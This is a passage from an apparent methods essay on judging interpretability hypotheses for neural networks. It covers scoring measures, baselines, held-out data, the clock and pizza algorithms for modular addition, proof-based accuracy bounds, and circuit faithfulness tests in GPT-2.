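The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, and with base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1. As with the entity-binding scores, a bad prediction can look good. The uniform guess has a divergence of only 0.09, which could be reported as "91% similarity". Some researchers also take the square root of the divergence, which changes A's score from 0.15 to 0.39. "One minus Jensen–Shannon" could therefore mean 0.85 or 0.61 for the same prediction.

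Correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the model's probabilities:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(q_i - \bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2 \sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2}}$$

Stretching all the predictions away from their mean doesn't change it, so it hardly penalizes overconfidence. That's how A and B both get 0.87. R² does penalize it, at least under one definition:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}$$

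A's squared errors add up to about twice those of the uniform guess, so its R² is −1.07. Many papers instead use "R²" for the squared correlation, which is 0.75 for both hypotheses. Taatgen and van Rijn use it that way in *Nice Graphs, Good R2, but Still a Poor Fit?* and note that no fixed value separates good fits from bad ones.

For a hypothesis that predicts a whole distribution, it makes sense to use both the KL divergence from the model to the hypothesis and the total variation distance. The KL divergence rises sharply when the hypothesis wrongly treats an outcome as nearly impossible, but a single tiny probability can make it enormous. The total variation distance is still easy to interpret when that happens.

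### Baselines and ceilings

The uniform guess, which assumes no hypothesis, beats hypothesis A on all four distances in the table. Reporting only that A predicts the right token and has a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.85 would make it look like a good hypothesis.

Rescaling makes this visible. If $s$ is a hypothesis's score, the rescaled score is

$$S = \frac{s - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

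A value of 0 is equal to the baseline, 1 is the best possible, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. The formula works whether high or low scores are better. With the uniform guess as the baseline and a perfect match as the ceiling, B gets 0.85 for KL divergence from the model, 0.86 for Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.60 for total variation. A gets −1.17, −0.59 and −0.33. The rescaled values still depend on the measure, but A is worse than the uniform guess on all three.

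A uniform guess is an easy baseline to beat, because a model's probabilities are rarely uniform. The model's average distribution over the prompts used for fitting is a harder one, which reflects how common each answer is but ignores the content of the prompt. If a model answers "yes" with a probability of about 0.9 whatever the question, predicting 0.9 every time will score very well, and a proposed mechanism has to beat that score to have explained anything. A simple rule such as "repeat the most recent name" is harder still to beat. The choice of baseline does not always change the result much. The entity-binding formula, for example, covers about 96% of the distance from a uniform guess to its oracle, and about 92% of the distance from the bell curve alone to the same oracle.

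The ceiling for a hypothesis depends on how much of the prompt it takes into account. A language model gives practically the same probabilities every time it runs on the same text, so a complete description of the model could match them perfectly. But most hypotheses use only a few features of the prompt. The clause-number hypothesis makes the same prediction whether Ann loves pie or jazz, though the model's probabilities will differ a little between the two. Such a hypothesis achieves the lowest possible average KL divergence from the model by predicting the mean of the model's distributions across all prompts with the same features.

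A researcher can estimate this ceiling by calculating the means on half the prompts and scoring them on the other half. If the hypothesis falls well short of the ceiling, it has the wrong numbers for the features it uses. If the ceiling is far from a perfect match, the hypothesis leaves out features that matter.

Other ceilings come from explanations researchers already trust. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran ten circuits whose mechanisms were known in advance and found that they gave the intact model's answer on 97.33% to 100% of new prompts. The published circuit for identifying a sentence's indirect object scored 99%. A new circuit that scores 97% on one of these tasks is therefore close to the best available, while one that scores 85% is well below it.

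Nguyen's work suggests a third kind of ceiling. He trained five models that differed only in the order of their training data, and measured how far apart their predictions were. We shouldn't expect a hypothesis based only on the training data to match one of these models much better than the models match each other. Nguyen found that simple statistical rules worked best where the five agreed, and he suggests treating the predictions where they disagreed as noise. That is reasonable for a theory of what models learn from their data, but it would be a mistake in a mechanistic explanation of one model, because the model's odd predictions have causes in its weights just as its ordinary ones do.

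A hypothesis needs to be compared with a baseline and a ceiling, even if it has already been compared with its rivals. *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* warns psychologists that the best-fitting of several models may still be invalid, and advises them to check each model's absolute fit before comparing them.

### What averaging hides

Suppose a researcher tests a hypothesis on two prompts, each with two possible answers:

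| | Model's probability for "Ann" | Predicted probability for "Ann" | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The hypothesis is wrong about the top answer both times, and its average distance from the model is 0.8. If the researcher averages the distributions before comparing them, the match is perfect.

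With total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaging the distributions across prompts before comparing them either makes the hypothesis look better or makes no difference, because the distance between two averages is never greater than the average of the distances. Averaging the logit difference causes the same problem, since a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest can have the right mean. The remedy is to calculate the distance for each prompt and report the spread as well as the average, because a mean KL divergence of 0.1 could come from a small error on every prompt or a large one on a few.

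Taatgen and van Rijn describe a case in which a good fit to average curves hid a bad model. Sixteen students alternately reproduced two time intervals, one of 2 seconds and one of about 3, and heard after each attempt whether it was too short or too long. The experimenters slowly shifted the target for the longer interval. Taatgen and van Rijn then simulated the students with two versions of a memory model that differed only in their parameter values. They had tuned one version to the average curves, and its R² was 0.97 on one curve and 0.81 on the other. The other version had R² values of 0.91 and 0.82, and larger errors on both curves.

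They then looked at how each attempt depended on the ones before it. After hearing that a short interval had been too short, students lengthened their next one by 110 milliseconds. The version with the better average curves lengthened it by 487 milliseconds, and the second version by 170. Taatgen and van Rijn had tuned the second version to these attempt-by-attempt effects, so its success there isn't independent evidence for it. But the first version did fail to match the students, and the average curves didn't show that failure.

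Pooling can also make a good model look bad. *Alleviating the concerns with the SDT approach to reasoning* combined data from 131 people who had judged arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. For the unbelievable conclusions, a statistical test rejected the model on the pooled data (p < 0.001), but when the model was fitted to each person separately, the test rejected it for only 4 of the 131. This is consistent with the rule about averages, because the individual fits had separate parameters for each person and the test becomes stricter as the amount of data grows. The test may also have been too weak to detect a poor fit in one person's data.

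### Free parameters and held-out data

A perfect fit is easy to get with enough adjustable numbers. The textbook chapter *Model Comparison* describes a 1976 spoof paper by "Sue Do Nihm", which claimed that the perceived strength of a stimulus is always a polynomial function of its physical intensity. The evidence was that a polynomial can fit any data perfectly. This is true if the polynomial has as many coefficients as there are data points, but it then swings wildly between the points.

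A hypothesis that applies softmax to a free logit for each candidate token can reproduce any distribution over those tokens in which every probability is above zero. If the logits can also change from prompt to prompt, the hypothesis will match the model on every prompt without predicting anything.

The number of free parameters is only a rough guide to a model's flexibility. According to *Model Comparison*, flexibility also depends on the form of the equation and the range of values each parameter may take. For example, two models of how people combine sight and sound have the same number of parameters, but the one with the nonlinear formula can fit a wider variety of results.

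Some of a modeller's choices don't appear in the formula. Taatgen and van Rijn point out that a modeller who needs another 50 milliseconds can add a step to the model, and no one will count the step as a parameter. In interpretability, similar choices include which layer to intervene on, which candidate tokens to use and what shape each term takes.

The results of Nguyen's study depend on a choice of this kind, which he discloses. His rules predict the next token from counts in the training data. Each rule keeps some of the recent tokens, ignores others, and treats the rest as wildcards. One rule might count what followed "the tired dog", and another what followed "the", any word, and then "dog". With up to six tokens of context, there are 233 distinct rules. For each text, Nguyen selected the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's. The selected rules agreed with the transformer's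 top token 79% of the time on children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

But the analyst selects the rule after seeing the model's answer. Suppose a model answers with the first of two names half the time and the second name the other half. The rules "always the first name" and "always the second name" would each match it half the time, but an analyst who could pick between them after seeing each answer would match it every time. For this reason, Nguyen calls his results a description rather than an explanation, which would have to predict in advance which rule applies. The figures of 79% and 68% are best read as an upper limit on how well these rules could do if someone found out what determines which rule the transformer follows.

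Held-out data protects against part of this problem. A simulation in *Model Comparison* generated data from a cubic equation with random noise added, then repeatedly fitted polynomials to 18 of 20 points and tested them on the other two. More complex polynomials always fitted the 18 points better, but the error on the held-out points was lowest near the true cubic and rose sharply at higher degrees, because the extra terms fitted noise.

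If researchers also choose among several hypotheses, they need a third set of data. When 20 equally good hypotheses get scores that differ only by luck, the highest score will be too high, and only fresh prompts can correct it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* gave its circuit-discovery methods one set of prompts, scored the resulting circuits on 100 others, and used another 100 to test how well each circuit reproduced the model's answers.

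Ordinary overfitting is less of a danger here than in psychology. A researcher can run a language model on a million prompts and get exact probabilities for each, so a formula with a few dozen weights has little noise to fit. The bigger risk is that the held-out prompts are too similar to the ones used to fit the formula. If every prompt comes from one template, a formula can succeed on the held-out prompts by capturing a regularity of the template. A small network trained to imitate the model, like Hinton and colleagues' digit classifier, could also do very well on held-out data without explaining the mechanism.

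### Could the hypothesis have failed?

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, made the best-known case against relying on close fits. They were writing about psychology, where researchers had long supported mathematical theories by showing that the equations could be made to fit the data. Roberts and Pashler called this a mistake, because a good fit leaves out three things that a reader needs to know:

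1. how flexible the theory is, or in other words what it could not have fitted;
2. how variable the data are, and so how firmly they rule out whatever the theory can't fit;
3. how likely other outcomes were, since the theory might have fitted any result that anyone would have expected.

All three apply to token probabilities. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model mixes two rules, "use the first name" and "use the most recent name", in some unknown proportion. On a single prompt with two names, the hypothesis can fit any probability from 0 to 1, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it. If the proportion has to be the same on every prompt, the hypothesis implies that the first name always gets the same probability. A model that gave the first name 0.9 on some prompts and 0.2 on others would then refute it. Five prompts with similar probabilities would still be weak support, because the next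 five might be different.

Researchers can easily overlook how likely other outcomes were. If they already know that a model nearly always answers some type of question correctly, no plausible result would count against a mechanism that leads to correct answers. A test is informative when the researcher can name a plausible result that the hypothesis rules out.

Roberts and Pashler also claimed that theories resting mainly on good fits have apparently never led to clear progress. This claim is harder to assess, because a theory that leads to progress soon gains other kinds of support, but their main argument doesn't depend on it. Roberts later wrote in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, published on Science 2.0, that the practice they had criticized continued.

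Some replies accepted the argument and tried to measure flexibility. Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed calculating the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict, arguing that a fit is more persuasive if the model could have fitted very little else. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, replied that this proportion is not a reliable guide. For a language model, for example, almost all conceivable distributions over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens are absurd, so excluding them does not make a hypothesis's fit more persuasive. A hypothesis could rule out 99.99% of possible distributions and still fit every plausible one. *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* requires that the theory could plausibly have failed the test.

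Palmeri (2019), in *On Testing and Developing Cognitive Models*, defends modellers who find the right prediction only after seeing the data. He had used a simple model to predict how people would sort unfamiliar objects into categories they had just learned, and some prominent patterns in the results surprised him. A related model called ALCOVE, which learns the categories step by step, produced those patterns. To check that ALCOVE wasn't so flexible that it could produce any pattern, he and a colleague ran tens of thousands of simulations across a dense grid of parameter values, and the patterns appeared under most of those values. Palmeri concludes that ALCOVE predicts the patterns, whether or not anyone knew this beforehand.

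He is right that what a model implies doesn't depend on when somebody works it out. The check addresses Roberts and Pashler's worry about flexible parameters, but it doesn't cover the choice of ALCOVE, which he made after the simpler model had failed. For a formula with a few dozen weights, drawing thousands of random sets of weights and seeing which features of the predicted distribution persist across draws would take minutes.

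Wills and Pothos (2012), in *On the adequacy of current empirical evaluations of formal models of categorization*, object to fitting new parameters to every data set. They prefer to count the findings whose order a model predicts correctly, provided the model isn't so flexible that it could also have predicted the wrong order. This standard is looser than a KL divergence because it ignores exact values, but it is stricter about the model's flexibility. It would count against the common practice of fitting new weights for each language model and task. A formula whose weights carried over from one task to another would deserve more confidence, even if its scores were somewhat lower.

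Researchers disagree most sharply about whether a model's correct predictions must also be unexpected. In *Considering Criteria for Model Modification and Theory Change in Psychology*, Hoffmann reads Roberts and Pashler as requiring this. He thinks the requirement is right for general theories but too strict for models, which researchers normally revise as results come in. By "unexpected" he means improbable under the rival theory, because a result that both theories predict can't help decide between them.

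Hoffmann's example is a model of eye movements in reading. Readers usually look longer at a word if they are about to skip the next one, and the model predicted this. Experiments then showed that they spend less time on the word before the skip if the skipped word is short or common. The modellers changed the model to fit. Hoffmann says the improved fit adds no support, since the model's original prediction had failed. But the revised model still contradicted its main rival, a theory in which readers attend to one word at a time, which has great difficulty explaining the shorter looks. He would accept a revision that respects the core of the theory and still conflicts with the competing theory, but he is suspicious of one that only allows more outcomes.

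His rule works well for mechanistic hypotheses. Suppose researchers claim that a model stores an exact clause number, and then find that names from other clauses also get some probability. Adding "plus some random error" only makes the hypothesis more permissive. If they instead propose that the stored number is blurred, the extra probability must go to names from neighbouring clauses, and a mechanism that looks up names directly gives no reason to expect that.

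An average score can hide a large difference between two hypotheses on a few prompts. Suppose two hypotheses make the same predictions on 90 of 100 prompts, with a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.99 to the model's token probabilities on each. On the other ten, one scores 0.95 and the other 0.60. Their averages are 0.986 and 0.951, so a paper on either could report at least 95% agreement. Researchers should score the ten prompts separately, because only those help in choosing between the hypotheses.

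## How exact can the prediction be when the algorithm is known?

Researchers can make their most exact predictions about small networks trained on a single mathematical task. Such a task has so few inputs that they can run the network on all of them, and they can use its mathematics to identify algorithms that might work. They can then state their hypothesis as a formula for every logit on every input. If two algorithms would produce different logits, researchers can calculate which inputs would show the difference and check the network's outputs on them.

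### Addition on a circle

The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the network computes a logit for each of the 113 possible answers $c$. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it soon got all of those right but almost none of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

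Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number into an angle. For some whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle, and $b$ becomes $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$. The attention and MLP layers multiply these coordinates together to get the angle of the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
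$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

For each candidate $c$, the output weights then combine these two values with the constants $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here that means $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime and $k$ is smaller than 113, $a+b-c$ must be a multiple of 113, so $c$ is the right answer.

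With one frequency, the right answer wins by very little, because the next-best candidates get a cosine of 0.998. But each frequency has different runners-up, so adding several cosines leaves only the right answer with a high total:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

The case of 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. The right answer is 2. With frequencies 1 and 2, and both weights $\alpha_k$ set to 1, the logits are:

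| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | 0.06 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer's logit is 0.38 higher than those of its neighbours, 1 and 3. Adding frequency 2, which gives those neighbours a negative value, increases the lead to 1.60. If both weights were 5 instead of 1, the probability of the right answer would rise from 0.59 to 0.9993. As with the entity-binding formula, the algorithm determines the pattern of the logits, but predicting a particular probability also requires measuring the weights.

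### How much the formula explains

The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues fitted one weight for each and compared the formula with all 1.44 million logits. It explained 95% of their variance with five adjustable numbers, compared with 44 in the entity-binding formula.

They then changed the network in various ways and measured its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. The loss would be 0 for a perfect network and is 4.73 for a uniform guess among 113 answers.

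| What the researchers did | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ran the intact network | 0.00000024 |
| Replaced the logits with the formula | 0.000000047 |
| Kept only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.000000072 |
| Kept only the ten directions in the MLP output that carry the key frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Removed those ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are one cosine and one sine for each key frequency. Without them, the network does worse than a uniform guess. Removing even one key frequency from the logits noticeably hurts performance, while removing any other frequency does not. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the key frequencies.

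Nanda and colleagues also treat the lower losses in the second, third and fourth rows as evidence for the formula. These losses show that the formula can do the task, but a formula that matched the network perfectly would have the same loss as the network. The intact network gives wrong answers a total probability of about 1 in 4 million, and the formula gives them about 1 in 21 million. The formula therefore misses about four-fifths of the network's probability of error, which must come mostly from the 5% of the variance that the formula leaves out.

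Next-token probabilities are almost useless for testing a mechanism in a network this accurate, because we can predict them to within one part in a million just by assuming the network always gives the right answer. The logits are informative because they also show how the wrong answers rank against one another.

Nanda and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps. The values along the ten directions should be multiples of $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, and such multiples accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in those values. The addition identity requires its two products to have equal weight. The measured weights were 44.6 and 43.6 for frequency 14, and 64.6 and 68.5 for frequency 42. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing these neurons with their expressions raised the loss by only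 3%.

Using the formula, the researchers also found that the network was building the algorithm long before its answers to new pairs improved. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. But when they kept only the key frequencies, that loss was already falling, and when they removed those frequencies, the loss on the training pairs rose.

### The clock and the pizza

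Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a network can add using a different algorithm and still get every answer right. They call this algorithm the "pizza" and the one described above the "clock". Using addition modulo 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights they fixed at a constant value. With constant attention, a head can only add information about $a$ to information about $b$, not multiply the two.

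The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle for $a$ and $b$. The midpoint lies inside the circle, either in the direction of the angle $w(a+b)/2$ or directly opposite. The MLP layer doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives $w(a+b)$ in both cases because half a turn doubled is a full turn. The doubling requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

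The drawback is that the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. That distance survives as an extra factor in the logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

For any given pair, the factor is the same for every $c$, so both formulas rank the candidates identically. They differ in how the right answer's logit varies across pairs. On a 12-hour clock with frequency 1, the clock formula always gives the right answer a logit of 1, while the pizza formula gives it 0.97 for 2 + 3, 0.50 for 1 + 5, and 0 for 1 + 7. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm produces the same logits for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8.

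With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but the factor still falls to 0.03 for the worst pairs. A pizza network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

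To tell the algorithms apart, they took the logit of the right answer for every pair and asked how much it depended on $a-b$. Their measure, "distance irrelevance", is

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread among all pairs}}$$

where spread means standard deviation. If $a-b$ completely determined the logit, $q$ would be 0. If it made no difference, $q$ would be close to 1. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

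A second measure uses gradients, which describe how a logit responds to small changes in the inputs. In a product $xy$, the effect of changing $x$ depends on the value of $y$, so the clock, which multiplies its inputs, should respond differently to changes in $a$ and in $b$, while in a sum the effects are the same. Zhong and colleagues found that the two gradients had a similarity of 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

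They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. Because both formulas contain the same cosine, a clock formula with the best possible weight would explain $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the variance even if a network followed the pizza formula perfectly. A clock fit of 75% or 80% might look respectable without the pizza formula for comparison, but it would be no reason to prefer the clock formula.

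### Which algorithm is it really?

Fitting all the circles at once gives the opposite result. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks with the same constant attention. In the network they studied most closely, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete logits and the pizza formula only 86%, even though this network could not have multiplied its inputs in the attention layer.

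The reason lies in the neurons. The ReLU function can be split into a linear part and an absolute-value part. On the logits from the absolute-value part, the pizza scored 99% and the clock 85%. Most neurons also responded weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term proportional to $-\cos w(a-b)\cos w(a+b-c)$, which helps the right answer most when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, exactly where the pizza fails. With this correction, the pizza's outputs look like a clock's. If the extra term had 0.4 times the weight of the main one, the factor in front of the cosine would stay between 0.40 and 0.71 for all pairs, instead of ranging from 0 to 1.

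Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind but thought they mattered little to the network's final predictions. That may be right for accuracy, but the circles have an effect on the logits that accuracy doesn't capture.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally in trained networks. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two from the clock and pizza study. In both of those, the first-layer neurons mostly added a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, which produces the pizza's disc of midpoints. They found the same disc in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. They also recomputed the two measures on every combination of inputs and answer, instead of using a random sample of 100 for the gradients. Neither measure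 always separated the designs.

They argue convincingly that the networks don't learn two entirely separate algorithms, but their results do show a difference. The gradient measure separates standard from constant attention fairly well, though with some overlap, and some neurons in the standard networks contain the kind of term that multiplication produces. Part of the disagreement is about how much two computations can differ and still count as one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both computations more abstractly, as versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it. They are the same at that level, but that description can't be used to predict how the logits should vary with $a-b$.

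Many networks fit neither formula. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with different widths and strengths of attention, as well as transformers with two to four layers. All of them added perfectly, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged their numbers on clean circles.

Researchers can miss a simple formula by analysing a network in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, with no compact description, because they were analysed with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so 2 is $3^2$, 6 is $3^3$ and 5 is $3^5$. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents, which gives $3^5$, or 5. When the paper relabels the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and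 the network turns out to be doing addition on a circle.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A score of 95% or 99% is not enough to tell whether the unexplained part is harmless. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

Anyone can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network, by running it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. A lower bound of 0% can be proved instantly but is useless. An explanation should make it possible to prove a useful bound in less time than running every input, by showing which inputs can be treated alike and which parts of the network can be ignored.

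The proof consists of a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the true accuracy, for any weights. The program uses the explanation to work out how far ahead the right answer should be, then assumes that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. If the right answer leads by 5 and the unexplained parts could reduce the lead by at most 3, the input counts as correct. If they could reduce it by 6, the input counts as an error, even though the network may well get it right.

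A false explanation can therefore produce a weak guarantee, but not a false one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly requires this, because otherwise an "explanation" could just assert that the accuracy is 100%. A researcher who doesn't understand the model at all can always get a tight bound by checking more cases, so a tight bound is evidence of understanding only if the proof is short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

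Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. For the input 20, 23, 5, 22, about 76% of the attention would go to 23, 22% to 22 and 2% to 20, so 23 gets the highest logit.

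Their second-longest proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right when the other numbers in this input are all 20s, and also when they are all 5s, then it is right for the mixture. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The table gives average results for some of their 102 proof strategies:

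| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

Using a little understanding of the network makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter loosens the bound by 25 more points. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple size rule more closely, as we'd expect if the bound measures the quality of the explanation.

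But the bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The last two rows differ only in how they add up two quantities that depend on the same variable. In another pair of strategies, which used the same explanation, a cruder way of limiting one leftover error reduced the guarantee from 63% to 0.0003%. A weak bound may mean that the explanation is bad, or that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof.

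This matters for the method's most interesting use, deciding between rival explanations. Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task for which two earlier papers had proposed different algorithms. A proof based on their new explanation was three times faster than running all the inputs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation. That counts in favour of the new one, although they had more reason to look hard for a proof that used it.

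### Errors that add up

Gross and colleagues had the most trouble simplifying several matrices in a row. The attention scores come from multiplying matrices together, and each matrix has a simple approximation with a small error. The proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, so it overestimates the total error by orders of magnitude and the guarantee is worthless. Multiplying out the full matrices would show that the errors don't build up, but a short proof is meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, shorter proofs may have to give guarantees that are only likely to hold.

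Even one layer can have a large gap between the guaranteed error and the real one. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how one becomes the other. For the pizza networks, Yip and colleagues explain this step as an approximate integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

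Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. When the researchers ran every input, they measured an error of 3% to 5%. Without running every input, they could only rule out errors larger than 48% to 70%, because they didn't fully understand how gaps between some rectangles make up for overlaps between others.

Error bounds can get much looser as layers are added. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, which is meant to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a separately trained tool that breaks a network's activations in many layers into one shared set of features. The error bound for each layer is the previous layer's bound, multiplied by the most that the layer could amplify it, plus a new error. If each of 12 layers could double an error and added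 0.01 of its own, the final bound would be about 41. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the recipe gave a meaningful bound for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

### What does not carry over to large language models

Researchers cannot run a large language model on every possible input. The addition network has 12,769 inputs, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token texts. Researchers can only test a sample, so they may never see the inputs on which two algorithms differ unless they work out in advance what to look for.

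They also lack the mathematics that suggested the formula. Someone who knows modular arithmetic might think of circles, but there is no theorem for guessing how a network should continue "The committee decided to". Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that analyzing even their small network took a great deal of manual work. Their network also lacked the rescaling step that complicates the logits of most language models.

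A guarantee about accuracy requires each input to have a correct answer, and most text has no single correct continuation. Gross and colleagues expect that their method could be extended to loss with only a little more work. But a bound on loss still describes how well the model predicts text. Testing an explanation against the model's next-token distribution would require a bound on the distance between that distribution and the one the explanation predicts.

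Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to this for real language models, including GPT-2. They study the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a model, and calculate an upper bound on the difference between the stand-in and the original for any input close to a given sentence, such as one with some words replaced by synonyms. The bound grew in later layers. A deliberate search for bad inputs also found larger differences there, so loose proofs don't fully explain the growth. Retraining one stand-in with the proof in mind cut its bound by about 90%. But the method handles one layer at a time, so even a small bound on the error in a layer's activations doesn't limit how far the next-token distribution could move.

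## What is shown when a circuit run on its own reproduces the output?

For nearly everything a large language model does, nobody has a formula that predicts every logit, so researchers usually use a weaker test called faithfulness, in which they ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the output changes.

The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small continues texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They hypothesized that the model finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left.

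### A circuit of 26 heads

Three groups of attention heads carry out the main steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") retrieve this position, which makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit. Four smaller groups help detect the repetition, work against the name movers, or act as their backups. The whole circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

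The faithfulness test had four steps:

1. Wang and colleagues ran the intact model on sentences built from 15 templates and recorded the logit difference between the two names. It averaged 3.56 in favour of the right one.
2. They filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", and averaged each head's activation over these sentences. The average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is.
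3. They ran the original sentences again, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where the hypothesis gives them no job.
4. They recorded the logit difference again. It was 3.10, or 87% of the original.

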